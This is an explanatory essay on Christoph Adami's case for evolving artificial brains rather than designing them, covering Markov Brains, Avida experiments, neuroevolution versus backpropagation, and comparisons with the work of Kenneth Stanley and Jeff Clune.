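# Christoph Adami's argument that artificial intelligence should be evolved, not designed

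## What Adami argues and why

Christoph Adami is a physicist and computational biologist at Michigan State University. He argues that engineers have failed to build human-like intelligence because they have tried to design it, and nobody understands brains well enough to do that. He proposes instead to evolve artificial brains inside a computer, move the best into robots, and let the robots learn about the world much as children do.

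Adami trained as a theoretical physicist. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he earned his doctorate at Stony Brook in 1991, worked at the California Institute of Technology, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Keck Graduate Institute, and became a professor at Michigan State in 2011. Biologists know him best for Avida, a system he co-created in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, letting researchers run evolution as an experiment. According to his laboratory biography, Michigan State University's *Dr. Christoph Adami*, he also pioneered the use of information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and prediction, in the study of evolution. The International Society for Artificial Life gave him its Lifetime Achievement Award in 2019. His 2024 book on biological information includes the chapter *The Making of Intelligence*.

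### Evolving a network and training one

An artificial neural network is a set of simple, connected units that pass signals to one another, roughly as neurons do in a brain, as the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley explains in O'Reilly's *Neuroevolution*. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's signal affects the next. Making a useful network means finding good weights, and sometimes also finding which units to connect.

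Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers of units, usually on large amounts of data and usually by gradient descent. The engineer first defines an error, E, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight w, how E would change if w changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

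w(new) = w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats the step many times.

An evolutionary algorithm doesn't need slopes. Most press coverage of Adami uses the term "genetic algorithm", an older name for one family of these methods. Randal Olson, who later earned his doctorate under Adami, explained the procedure in a 2012 post also called *Neuroevolution*. The program usually starts with a population of random candidates. It scores each one on a task, using a rule called the fitness function. It then makes more copies of the better scorers for the next generation, adds small random changes to the copies, and repeats the cycle until the candidates master the task.

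Suppose a network has a single weight w and its error is E = (w − 3)², so the best value is 3. Gradient descent calculates which direction reduces the error. At w = 1 the slope is −4, so with a learning rate of η = 0.1 it moves the weight to 1.4. An evolutionary algorithm finds the direction by trial. It makes altered copies of the weight, say 0.7, 1.2 and 1.5, scores them all, and lets 1.5 leave the most offspring because its error is lowest.

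Neuroevolution uses an evolutionary algorithm to produce neural networks, setting their weights, wiring or both. It usually takes many more trials, but it needs only a score. That suits robot control, one of the applications Olson's post mentions, because it is easy to measure how far a robot walked but nearly impossible to write down the correct motor command for every moment of the walk.

Evolution and learning can also work together. *Machine Learned Learning Machines* (Sheneman and Hintze, 2017) separates them by timescale, with genetic algorithms working over many generations and machine learning applying feedback until a system performs well enough. An evolved network can also learn during its lifetime, and Adami's proposal depends on this. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund, Olson and colleagues, 2017) describes the networks his laboratory works with, which are made of small computational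 components whose functions and connections both evolve.

### The argument in steps

On 3 March 2015 Adami gave an invited talk titled *The Evolutionary Path Towards Sentient Robots* at the American Physical Society's March Meeting in San Antonio, Texas. He wrote in the abstract that engineers had pursued human-level machine intelligence for over fifty years with only limited success, in specialized areas such as chess, and said he would name the central reason. His answer, which appeared the day before in the Society's press release *Evolving robot brains* (2015), was that "we don't understand how our own brains work." The science writer Shannon Palus covered the talk for the Society's newspaper in *Breeding a Better Robot* (2015). Adami restated the argument on his blog in *What gets your attention?* (2024).

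1. To design a machine with human-like intelligence, people would have to understand how brains work.
2. They do not understand how brains work.
3. They do understand how evolution works, and they can speed it up inside a computer. Adami's group runs its algorithm for thousands of generations, and sometimes for hundreds of thousands.
4. Evolution produces things that work whether or not anybody understands them, and it has already made intelligence at least once.
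5. Researchers should therefore evolve brains in simulated worlds and transplant the best ones into physical robots.
6. The robots will start out as infants, with instincts and a capacity to learn, and will reach human-level intelligence through years of exploration and teaching.

Adami said in the press release that this childhood would last "a decade or two", and told Palus that people might wait 10 or 15 years before the robots were worth taking seriously. He also argues that such robots pose no threat because their childhood is so slow.

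Much of the argument depends on its opening premise, which Adami treats as obvious. But people have often built things before they understood them. Steam engines, for example, worked for about a century before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. Adami could fairly reply that early engineers worked by trial and error, which is closer to evolution than to design. But then his argument is only against design from a blueprint. Nothing in the six steps favours an evolutionary algorithm over any other automatic method that produces working systems without one.

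The claim to understand evolution also has a gap. Biologists know that evolution works through copying, variation and selection, but to evolve a human-like mind on purpose, a researcher would also need to know which conditions favour one, and that is much less clear. Olson (2012), in *David Eagleman*, a post about how to approach AI, wrote that neuroevolution might help to answer what challenges required ancient organisms to evolve intelligence. If that is still a research question, speeding up evolution may only produce the wrong result sooner. Adami's candidate answer is that the simulated worlds must be complicated and must force the robots to deal with one another.

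### "Not yet understood" and "too complex"

Two reasons for giving up on design are easy to confuse. One is that nobody understands brains yet. The other is that brains are too complex to engineer by hand, however far neuroscience advances. The first would justify evolution only as a stopgap until neuroscientists worked out how the brain operates, while the second would still apply after that.

Adami made the claim of ignorance in the press release and again in the 2024 post, where he wrote that people can make artificial intelligence but cannot design it because they do not really know how brains work. He also made it to Palus. At the same meeting, Seyoung Kim of IBM had presented a device that imitates a synapse, the junction between two neurons, and that could make neural networks smaller and more efficient. Adami thought better components did not address the problem, because neuroscientists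 do not yet understand the whole brain well enough to build it in hardware. He does not claim in any of these statements that engineering a brain is impossible in principle.

The argument from the brain's complexity comes from people around Adami. Arend Hintze, a long-standing collaborator at Michigan State, gave the clearest version in *Evolving our way to artificial intelligence* (2016). He argued that researchers cannot wait for neuroscience and psychology to explain the brain, and that waiting would not yield a simple algorithm for it anyway, because evolution cobbled the brain together without a simple modular plan. He also argued that engineers cannot build what they cannot define, and he admitted that "cognitive abilities comparable to that of a human" is a fuzzy goal.

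In a post on neuroevolution, Olson makes the point in practical terms by asking readers to imagine hand-coding a system that could do everything a human brain does. Tehrani-Saleh (2021), in *The Evolution of Fundamental Neural Circuits for Cognition in Silico*, a dissertation from Adami's group, draws on the ideas that scientists still know very little about nervous systems and that sophisticated animal behaviour is hard to reverse-engineer.

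These writers share an outlook with Adami, but the claim of complexity is theirs, and it is the harder one to defend. Hintze is probably right that no simple algorithm explains the brain, but a design does not have to be simple. Engineers divide up the work of building processors and aircraft that no single person fully understands, so the complexity argument also needs the claim that a brain cannot be divided up like that. Hintze's remark about the missing modular plan suggests this, but he does not argue it at any length.

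### Special-purpose and general intelligence

Adami accepts that engineers have built impressive machines, but he calls what they have achieved "special-purpose intelligence", meaning a robot that does one complicated thing well and little else. Palus's examples from the time were robots that vacuum floors, beat champions at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, or drive cars. She added that nobody would want a robot vacuum cleaner to drive a car. A system with general intelligence, by contrast, could handle many kinds of problems, including new ones.

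His colleagues made the same distinction about two programs that had beaten top human players. In 2012 Olson used Watson, the IBM system that had beaten the *Jeopardy!* champions, as his example of a program that people spend hundreds of hours hand-coding and tuning for a single task. In 2016, after a program by David Silver and colleagues beat a top player at the board game Go, Hintze found the feat impressive but did not consider it a big step towards the thinking machines of the movies. He wanted a machine that could do different things.

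Some of the supporting detail is out of date. Palus wrote in 2015 that computers had trouble recognizing faces and learning spoken languages, but they now handle faces and speech routinely. Adami's position has changed less. In October 2024, when chatbots built by deep learning were already in wide use, he wrote that nobody had yet succeeded in making artificial intelligence. He had just asked whether anyone can make brain models that behave just like human brains, and he treated that as the same question, so a system that writes good essays and passes examinations may still not meet his standard.

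Evolved brains also do poorly by this standard. An evolutionary algorithm with one task in its fitness function produces a specialist too, and by 2015 Adami's group had evolved brains only for particular tasks, such as staying inside a circle, navigating a maze, catching falling objects, or leaving and re-entering a room in a certain order. Olson suggested evolving networks on a whole set of tasks. In the 2015 statements, it is only a hope that this would lead from many narrow skills to a general one, and experiments would have to test it.

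### Intelligence as a response to uncertainty

Adami has worked the programme out at greater length in a column for the journal *Artificial Life*. It began in 2021 with "A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence Research". "Making Artificial Brains: Components, Topology, and Optimization" followed in 2022. It covers the units that make up artificial neural networks (the technology behind deep learning), how those units connect, and how researchers optimize the networks. "The Elements of Intelligence" came out in 2023 and "How Brains Perceive the World" in 2024. His Michigan State University laboratory's list of papers, *Publications*, runs to 2025 and includes no fifth instalment.

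The column makes a more modest claim for evolution than the 2015 publicity did. According to the press release, Adami "believes" that evolving robot brains in complicated, social worlds is "the best path" to self-aware intelligence. In *The Elements of Intelligence*, Adami (2023) describes the subject of the series as "one possible path" towards general intelligence in machines. The two phrases are not strictly comparable, because the first is a press officer's paraphrase and the second is Adami's own. But he has not softened his claim that people cannot design artificial intelligence, which he states flatly in the 2024 post.

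In the 2023 instalment, Adami asks what intelligence is, because anyone who wants to evolve it should know which features matter. His guiding principle is that intelligence is an evolutionary response to uncertain environments and that it serves primarily to increase an organism's fitness. He describes it as a trait, biological or computational, that lets its bearer reduce its uncertainty about the world and use the information gained to compete, cooperate and find resources without coming to harm. An intelligent system perceives its surroundings, extracts the features that matter to it, makes predictions and plans from what it senses and remembers, and acts on them. Adami sets out five elements of intelligence, among them categorization, memory, prediction and learning. He leaves sensors and motors aside to concentrate on what happens between them.

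"Uncertainty" has a precise meaning here. Adami uses the measure that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced in 1948:

H(X) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ)

In the column, p(xᵢ) is the probability of meeting an object of category xᵢ in the world X, and the sum runs over all the categories. H is largest when every category is equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. Adami told the physicist Sean Carroll in the podcast episode *Christoph Adami on How Information Makes Sense of Biology* that information is the difference between the largest possible uncertainty and the actual uncertainty. In other words, information is whatever allows its owner to predict better than chance.

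His example on the podcast was a set of lost car keys. The owner knows from experience that they are in his pocket 90% of the time and in each of ten other places 1% of the time. If all eleven places were equally likely, the uncertainty would be about 3.46 bits (using logarithms to base 2). The owner's experience reduces it by about 2.66 bits, to about 0.80. If the pocket turns out to be empty, the uncertainty rises to about 3.32 bits, which is why people feel they know less after looking.

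Adami connects this to evolution through his view that information always depends on context. He asked Carroll to imagine a virus that replicates well until the patient takes an antiviral drug. Its genetic sequence stays the same, but the information in it is now about the environment before the drug and no longer helps the virus copy itself. He concluded that in biology, information about how to live in an environment is almost the same thing as fitness in that environment. He also distinguished the information in a genome from what a brain acquires during its lifetime. This distinction helps explain why uncertain surroundings would favour intelligence. Inherited instincts would be enough in a world that never changed, but when conditions vary within a single lifetime, a creature benefits from gathering information as it lives.

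The definition is usefully measurable, but it supports the case against design less than it may seem to. The part about fitness explains why intelligence arose in animals. The operative part, about reducing uncertainty and using the information, describes what a system does, regardless of how it came about. A network trained by gradient descent could meet that part of the definition as well as an evolved one.

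### Models of other brains

Adami wants to create machines that are not only intelligent but sentient, meaning that they can perceive and feel. In 2015 he proposed doing this by evolving robots in the same world, where they would have to anticipate one another and so form models of other robots' brains. Such robots "are thinking about thinking", he said in the press release, adding, "We believe this is the onset of consciousness."

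The task Adami described required several robots to remember the order in which they left a room and then return in the same order or in reverse. This is hard, he said, because the robots have to identify each other. They seemed to solve it by signalling their roles with certain motions. That is striking because nobody scripted it, but it is weak evidence that one robot was modelling another's brain. A fixed response to a fixed signal would produce the same behaviour, and many insects coordinate in roughly this way. To tell whether the robots model each other, someone would have to look inside their evolved brains for states that track what another robot is about to do.

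Even a robot with a detailed model of its neighbour's brain might feel nothing. Some philosophers, like Adami, connect consciousness with the capacity to represent mental states, but in the press release he offers this as a belief without arguing for it. Hintze was more tentative. If AI evolved, he wrote, it might go through the same steps that shaped the human brain, and those could include equivalents of fear and probably empathy.

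Adami opened his 2023 column by asking whether machines can ever be sentient, what dangers the attempt would bring, and whether it is ethical to try. He also addressed a well-known objection from the philosopher John Searle, who held that the zeros and ones in a computer have no meaning of their own, whereas thoughts are about things. Adami answers that information theory quantifies this link between symbols and the things they represent, in computers as in people. This answers part of the objection, because an experimenter can measure how much a brain's internal states reveal about the world, and so can test "aboutness" in a laboratory. But Searle could accept the measurement and still deny that the machine understands anything.

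## How Adami's laboratory evolves brains, and what it found

Adami's laboratory uses Markov Brains because measuring how much a brain's internal states reveal about the world requires a brain that is completely open to inspection. Jeffrey Edlund wrote the first version for a study of maze-running agents published in 2011, and Hintze, Olson and others later adapted it for work on swarms, predators and learning. The technical introduction *Markov Brains* explains how these networks work and how to evolve them.

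### Inside a Markov Brain

A Markov Brain has nodes, which hold numbers, and gates, which change those numbers. In many of the laboratory's experiments a node holds only a 0 or a 1. Sensor nodes receive signals from the world, motor nodes control the agent's movements, and hidden nodes sit between them. The brain runs through the same cycle over and over:

1. The program writes what the agent senses into the sensor nodes.
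2. Each gate reads its input nodes, looks up the matching row in its table, and writes the result to its output nodes. All the gates do this at once, which takes the brain from its state at time t to its state at time t + 1.
3. The program reads the motor nodes and moves the agent, which changes what the agent senses next.

A Markov Brain's memory comes from loops in its wiring. If a gate writes to a hidden node and that gate or another reads the node on the next step, information can stay in the brain after it has disappeared from the sensors. The wiring is also sparse. Each gate typically has at most four inputs and four outputs, whereas in a conventional layered network every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

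The gates come from a genome, a list of up to 20,000 numbers, most of which code for nothing. The program scans the list for pairs of numbers that mark the start of a gene, such as 42 followed by 213 for one common type of gate. The next two numbers set how many inputs and outputs the gate has, the ones after that determine which nodes it reads from and writes to, and the rest of the gene fills in its table.

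Mutations act on the genome, and the program then builds a new brain from the altered list. A point mutation replaces a single number. It may change one entry in a table, move a connection to another node, or break a start marker so that a whole gate disappears. A deletion removes 256 to 512 consecutive numbers, enough to wipe out a gate, since a probabilistic gate takes up about 300. A duplication copies a stretch of the same length and inserts it elsewhere. The brain may then have a spare gate that later mutations can alter while the original keeps working.

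Most gates keep the same table throughout the agent's life, but feedback gates change theirs, raising the probability of a recent output after positive feedback and lowering it after negative feedback. Adami's plan needs a mechanism like this because he expects his robots to learn for years, but the experiments described below did not depend on it.

### One mutation, worked through

A gate with two binary inputs and one output has 2⁴ = 16 possible deterministic tables, because the output for each of the four input combinations can be 0 or 1. Suppose an agent should move only when exactly one of its two sensors detects something. Its parent's gate computes OR, which is right for three of the four input combinations. A point mutation flips the output for when both sensors detect something, which turns the gate into XOR ("exclusive or") and makes it right for all four.

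| A | B | Correct output | Parent (OR) | Mutant (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To turn this into offspring, take the scoring rule that Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, applied to a block-catching task. A brain starts with a score of 1, which the program multiplies by 1.1 for every correct action and divides by 1.1 for every wrong one. After one test on each combination, the parent has 1.1³ ÷ 1.1 = 1.21 and the mutant has 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46. The program fills the next generation by drawing parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. In a population of 100 with a single mutant, the mutant's expected number of offspring is

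100 × 1.4641 / (99 × 1.21 + 1.4641) ≈ 1.21

while each of the others can expect slightly less than one. That is a small edge, and the mutant still has about a 30% chance of leaving no offspring at all. But the advantage compounds. Ignoring further mutations, the average number of copies after ten generations is about six.

### Avida and the EQU function

In that example, the parent was only one mutation away from the answer. Most useful abilities need many changes that work only in combination, and it is less obvious how evolution could find those. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested this in Avida. Adami, one of the paper's four authors, had created Avida with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*.

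Avida's organisms are programs that copy themselves, so the ones that get more processor time reproduce faster. The experimenters gave extra time to any program that performed one of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The two easiest functions doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU ("equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU is the opposite of XOR and outputs a 1 wherever its two inputs match. The programs had only one logic instruction, NAND ("not and"), and EQU requires at least five NAND operations, plus instructions that move the data around. Each population had room for 3,600 organisms and began with copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could replicate but could perform none of the nine functions.

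When all nine functions earned a reward, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The experimenters then withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 different combinations, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%), at least once under each combination. When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though they tried more different genomes on average (about 21.5 million) than the populations rewarded for all nine functions (12.2 million).

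Because Avida records every ancestor, Lenski and colleagues could trace how EQU arose. In the population they examined most closely, it appeared at the 111th step from the ancestor, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Eighteen of those steps were harmful. The step just before EQU disabled NAND, one of the easy functions, and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU needed this harmful mutation. EQU depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions.

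This is good evidence for Adami's claim that evolution can build complicated working things without a designer's blueprint, but it also shows how much depends on the environment. The researchers anticipated the objection that rewarding simpler functions had biased the result, and replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly such useful intermediates. That is a fair answer for biology, but it is less reassuring for an engineer, because somebody had to know that NOT and AND were worth rewarding on the way to EQU. The 36 partial regimes reduce this problem by showing that no particular function was essential. Some collection of useful intermediates was still needed, though, and nobody has a comparable list for human-level intelligence.

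### Catching blocks and the measure R

The block-catching task rewarded a behaviour and left the brain to find a way to produce it. The agent sits on the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid while blocks fall diagonally towards it, one at a time. It must catch blocks two units wide and avoid those four units wide. It has four upward-looking sensors with a two-unit blind spot in the middle, so most sensor readings at any one moment could come from either size of block. To succeed, it must compare readings from two or more moments and predict where the block will land.

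Marstaller and colleagues gave each brain four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten hidden nodes. They evolved populations of 100 for 10,000 generations, testing every brain on all 80 possible combinations of starting position, size and direction, and repeated the experiment 200 times. They did the same with conventional artificial neurons whose wiring could also evolve. Eighteen of the 200 Markov Brain runs produced a perfect player. None of the conventional networks played perfectly, although the best made 77 correct decisions out of 80 and the networks' scores were still improving.

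The main purpose was to find out whether these brains had formed internal models of their world. The researchers defined representation, R, as the information that the brain's internal state M carries about the environment E beyond what the sensors S show at that moment. In the language of information theory it is a conditional mutual information:

R = I(E ; M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

H(E | S) is the uncertainty about the world for someone who can see only the sensors, and H(E | S, M) is the uncertainty that remains when that person can also see the brain's hidden and motor nodes. Suppose the sensors currently show nothing and the block is equally likely to be moving left or right, so the uncertainty is one bit. If the brain has stored the direction from a moment ago, seeing its nodes removes all of that uncertainty and R is one bit, whereas R is zero for a brain without memory. R is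 also zero for a digital camera, however sharp its picture, because its internal state only repeats what is on its sensor.

R rose along with fitness over the 10,000 generations in both types of network, and rose further in the Markov Brains. Marstaller and colleagues plot the increase as an average over the 200 runs but give no figure for it. At the end of the runs, Markov Brains with higher R tended to be fitter, with a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match. For the conventional networks the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. The Markov Brains' movements also came to depend less on current sensor readings and more on internal states, and their nodes carried more information about the state of the world two steps earlier than about its present state.

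Together these results make a fairly strong case that the Markov Brains evolved to remember and use facts about their surroundings. This is less surprising than it may sound, because no brain can do the task well without memory. Some of the conventional networks played nearly perfectly despite the missing correlation, so either R misses part of what they were doing or a high R is less closely tied to success than it seemed from the Markov Brains. R also depends on what the experimenters count as the world. Here they reduced it to four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was active, which side of the agent the block was on, its size, and its direction.

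The researchers also wrote out the complete logic of one perfect brain in eight equations. They still described such designs as "epistemically opaque", meaning that someone can know every rule without understanding why the whole thing works. Adami's argument allows for this, but it means that evolving a brain postpones the problem of understanding it.

### Evolution against backpropagation

The block-catching experiment compared two kinds of network trained by the same method. *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* (Hintze and Adami, 2022) compares neuroevolution and backpropagation on the same network, which is closer to the dispute between Adami and mainstream AI research.

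The researchers used a small recurrent network, which feeds its previous state back into itself, with four inputs, 16 recurrent nodes and eight outputs. It had to identify which of eight blocks it had seen, each large or small, bright or dark, and on the left or the right. The block appeared for two consecutive steps out of four, starting early, in the middle or late, so the network had to remember it until the end. They trained networks until they had 50 from evolution and 50 from backpropagation that performed the task perfectly. Because the experiment required equal performance, it cannot show that either method makes better networks.

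The researchers compared how information flowed inside the networks by measuring transfer entropy, which is how much the present state of some nodes helps to predict another node's next state, beyond what can be predicted from that node's own present state. In the evolved networks, groups of three nodes passed on the most information per node, compared with groups of two in the networks trained by backpropagation. As the groups grew, the evolved networks also passed on more information in total. They lost less performance when the researchers added random noise to the connection weights.

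Hintze and Adami attribute this robustness to redundancy, since larger groups of nodes can protect the information they carry. A simpler cause may be that evolution keeps making random changes to the weights, so a network that tolerates them leaves more working offspring. Adami and others reported a version of this effect, called "survival of the flattest", in Avida in 2001. If that is the cause here, an engineer might get the same benefit from backpropagation by adding noise to the weights during training, which this study did not try.

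The data do not fully support the paper's conclusion that backpropagation improves a network's function without regard to its structure, while neuroevolution improves both. Fitness depended only on how well the network classified blocks, and its wiring diagram was fixed. The evolved networks had more weights at or near zero, but the overall spread of weights was very similar for the two methods. The comparison covers one simple task, one small architecture and one version of each method. The paper describes its gradient descent method as plain stochastic gradient descent in one place and as a variant called ADAM in another. Transfer entropy can also miss information that passes through an XOR operation.

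The paper's figures also allow a rough comparison of how much computation each method needed. Evolution took more than 2,000 generations of 100 networks, or over 200,000 complete tests, before all 50 populations had succeeded. Backpropagation took 5,000 passes through the training examples for each network. A pass takes more computation than a test, because the program must also calculate the slopes, but evolution still needed far more computation overall.

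### Brains that misjudge time

One of the laboratory's recent results concerns a mistake people make when judging how long a tone lasts. Ali Tehrani-Saleh and Adami first reported in 2021 that evolved brains perceive time much as people do. They published a fuller account in 2024 with the Michigan State psychologist Devin McAuley, and Adami described the work in his blog post that year. In McAuley's earlier experiments, people heard a steady rhythm of tones containing one "oddball" at a different pitch, and judged whether it was longer or shorter than the rest. They tended to judge the oddball too short when it came early and too long when it came late.

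The team evolved 50 Markov Brains, in separate runs, to make the same judgement. Each had one node to receive the tone, one to signal the answer and 14 for the processing in between. Most evolved to do it perfectly in under 2,000 generations. The task was harder for them when the rhythm was slower, almost exactly as Weber's law predicts. Under this law, the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the size of the stimulus.

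During evolution the oddball had always arrived on the beat. When the researchers shifted it, the brains made the same errors as McAuley's volunteers, and this time the researchers could see why. In one case the normal tone lasted five time units, and the oddball lasted six but began two units early. It therefore ended when an on-time tone of four units would have ended, and the brain classified it as short. The evolved circuit ignored when a tone began, because that moment had never varied and only the tone's end carried information.

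Nobody selected the brains for the illusion, so their match with human behaviour is more impressive than a high score on the task would be. It supports using evolved brains as models for psychology, because they can suggest an explanation that researchers can then look for in people. That explanation may not hold for people, since the evolved brains had never been exposed to an off-beat tone, while any adult has heard countless irregular sounds. The shortcut also seems to come more from what the brains experienced during evolution than from evolution as a method, and a network trained by gradient descent on the same on-beat tones might well learn it too.

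Adami's *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a more recent paper with Hintze, then forthcoming in *npj Complexity*, on using artificial agents to promote cooperation in the public goods game. In that game, the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player is tempted to leave contributing to the others.

### From sixteen nodes to a human brain

The experiments support the least ambitious part of Adami's programme. They show that random variation and selection can produce memory, prediction and a usable internal model in networks that nobody wired by hand, and that researchers can then measure what information those networks hold. But these brains had only 16 binary nodes, which allow 65,536 possible states. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, each far more complicated than a node that is on or off.

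The software does not impose that limit. *Markov Brains* mentions a version by David Knoester that allowed thousands of states. The standard genome is a tighter constraint, because its 20,000 numbers can fit fewer than 70 non-overlapping probabilistic gates, but experimenters can raise that number too. The harder problem is searching for brains that perform well. Each block-catching run tested 100 brains on 80 blocks for 10,000 generations, or 80 million falling blocks, and only 9% of the Markov Brain runs ended with a perfect player.

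Like the brains, the tasks are far from requiring human-level intelligence. An agent that catches small blocks has 20 time steps to make one correct decision. It does not use language, form long-term plans or apply what it knows to an unfamiliar problem. All the agents described here were simulated, so these experiments do not test Adami's proposal to move evolved brains into robots and teach them.

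A useful next experiment would measure how the number of generations needed grows as the task gets harder and the brain gets larger. If that number rises slowly, more computing power might let the method evolve much more capable brains. If it multiplies with each new ability, as the failure to evolve EQU without intermediate rewards suggests it could, faster computers will help much less than a better choice of what to reward. None of these studies measured that growth, so they provide no basis for estimating how long evolving a human-like mind would take.

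## How Stanley's and Clune's proposals compare

Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune agree with Adami that the evolution of brains is a reason to consider alternatives to designing AI by hand. Much of their work is about what an evolutionary algorithm should reward when nobody knows the route to the goal, a problem that the EQU experiment raised. Stanley spent years on neuroevolution at the University of Central Florida and now works at the company Lila Sciences. Clune is at the University of British Columbia. They have collaborated and share many ideas, but Clune would automate more of the process than Stanley or Adami would.

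### Stanley's case for evolving the architecture

Stanley's essay for O'Reilly starts close to Adami's position. He wrote that the evolution of brains is the only known process that has produced strong intelligence, so neuroevolution has a proof of concept that no other branch of AI can match. He also objects that gradient descent only adjusts the weights of existing connections. In deep learning, a researcher usually has to decide what connects to what, whereas evolution determined this for the human brain, with its roughly 100 trillion connections. Stanley (2013) cautiously concluded in *The Case for Evolution in Engineering Brains*, an abstract for a conference talk, that real neural organization "may in part require the delicate hand of evolution".

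Evolution had a whole planet and billions of years to produce intelligence, so this proof of concept doesn't show that the method is practical for engineers. The argument about architecture is stronger, and it allows for using both evolution and gradient descent. Stanley noted that by 2017 Google was using evolution to search for network structures that it then trained with gradient descent.

Stanley's best-known method is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which he published with his doctoral adviser Risto Miikkulainen in 2002. It starts with very simple networks. Mutations change their weights and can also add a connection or a neuron, so the networks grow over the generations. Earlier algorithms had trouble combining two parents, because different networks can do the same job with different arrangements of weights. NEAT puts a historical marking on each new gene, which lets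 the program line up the genes that two parents have in common. A new neuron usually makes a network worse at first, so selection tends to remove it before later mutations can tune it. NEAT groups similar networks into species to give new structures time to improve.

NEAT needs one gene for every connection, which becomes unworkable for large brains. Stanley wrote that even if a network gained one connection a second, the sun would burn out before the network had 100 trillion. It would in fact take about 3.2 million years, which is well within the sun's lifetime but still impractical. Markov Brains have a similar limitation because each gate needs its own gene.

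Stanley proposed the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the coordinates of a position and outputs a value for it. A few genes can therefore describe a large pattern with symmetries and repetitions. When the pattern specifies the connections of a second network, the method can evolve networks with hundreds of thousands to millions of connections.

### Novelty search and stepping stones

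Stanley's more radical idea is that selecting for the goal can prevent evolution from reaching it. His example is a simulated robot that has to learn to walk. Early on, the robots that travel farthest may lurch forward, while another swings its legs rhythmically but falls over. Selecting for distance eliminates the robot that falls over, although rhythmic leg movement is the better starting point for walking. Stanley calls such intermediates stepping stones.

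Novelty search, which he invented with his student Joel Lehman, ignores fitness and selects candidates whose behaviour differs from what has come before. The usual measure is the average distance between a candidate x and the k most similar behaviours seen so far, y₁ to yₖ:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, yᵢ)

Suppose an experimenter records two numbers for each robot, metres travelled and leg swings, and earlier robots scored (2, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 1). A new robot that lurches forward scores (4, 0), and another that swings its legs but falls over scores (0, 6). With k = 2, the lurching robot's novelty is about 1.2 and the swinging robot's is about 6.1. Selection for distance would favour the lurching robot, but novelty search would favour the swinging one.

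The example also shows that a person still has to decide which differences are interesting. If the experimenter had recorded only distance, the algorithm could not have distinguished the swinging robot from one that collapsed at once. Deciding this may be easier than choosing the stepping stones in advance, as the EQU researchers did. Stanley argues that nobody can choose those stepping stones in advance for an ambitious goal.

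Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, reports mixed results for novelty search. It can solve problems that a direct search for the goal cannot, and it produced more compact networks that behaved in more varied ways after small changes. But those networks did not adapt faster to new tasks when Clune and his colleagues tested them. Clune also argues that novelty alone would not reproduce what happened on Earth, where organisms in each niche also compete to be good at something. He and others therefore developed "quality diversity" algorithms, which look for many different kinds of solution and keep the best of each.

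### Adami on the robot that learned to limp

One of these algorithms connects Adami's work directly with Clune's. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues described robots that recover from damage. *Nature* published the final version in May 2015. Before any damage, an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites tries thousands of movements in simulation and maps the best one it finds of each type. When the six-legged robot breaks a leg, it tries a movement that should work according to the map, measures the result, updates the estimates for similar movements, and tries again. Clune says recovery takes one to two minutes.

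In *Robots with instincts*, a commentary *Nature* ran alongside the paper, Adami (2015) praised the robots for drawing on simulated experience as if by instinct. He attributed much of their success to the body. Thirty-six parameters control the six-legged robot, but most combinations make no sense for a machine of that shape, so the useful ones occupy a far smaller space. He explained that a searcher on a line needs to test only two directions, compared with six in three-dimensional space. By the same count, a 36-dimensional space has 72.

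Adami doubted that the method would scale up to general problem-solving, because people had designed the algorithm by hand, whereas the brain's procedure came from millions of years of evolution. He suggested giving up on designing brains and letting evolution "create for us what we do not understand, one more time". He also wrote that people may never understand their brains in terms of information processing. This is a stronger claim than his remark to the press two months earlier that people do not understand their brains now, and it would make evolution more than a temporary substitute for design.

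The robot is an awkward example for this conclusion. The algorithm that builds its map is essentially evolutionary, as Adami pointed out, but the robot's quick recovery also depends on a hand-designed statistical method that chooses what to try next. The combination worked because each method suited its task, which fits Clune's general position better than Adami's.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

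In a 2019 paper, Clune contrasts two routes to general AI. On the "manual path", researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, such as memory, attention and planning, and then assemble them. He doubts the second stage most, because the parts interact unpredictably. The successful attempts he cites combined only about six to thirteen parts, but an intelligent machine might need dozens or hundreds.

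Clune's alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which learns as much of the system as possible. He cited natural evolution and the history of machine learning in support. Researchers spent decades hand-coding the features that computer vision systems should look for, but from about 2012, systems that learned their own features overtook the hand-coded ones. Clune expected learned network designs and learning methods to overtake hand-designed ones in the same way. He thought an AI-GA was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain and recommended pursuing both.

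Clune's argument differs from Adami's because, in Clune's account, engineers who design AI by hand do not have to understand the brain. They can use any component that works. Clune treats the faithful copying of brains as a separate "mimic path", which he considers unlikely to be the fastest. Adami's premise that builders of human-like intelligence must first understand the brain applies mainly to that path.

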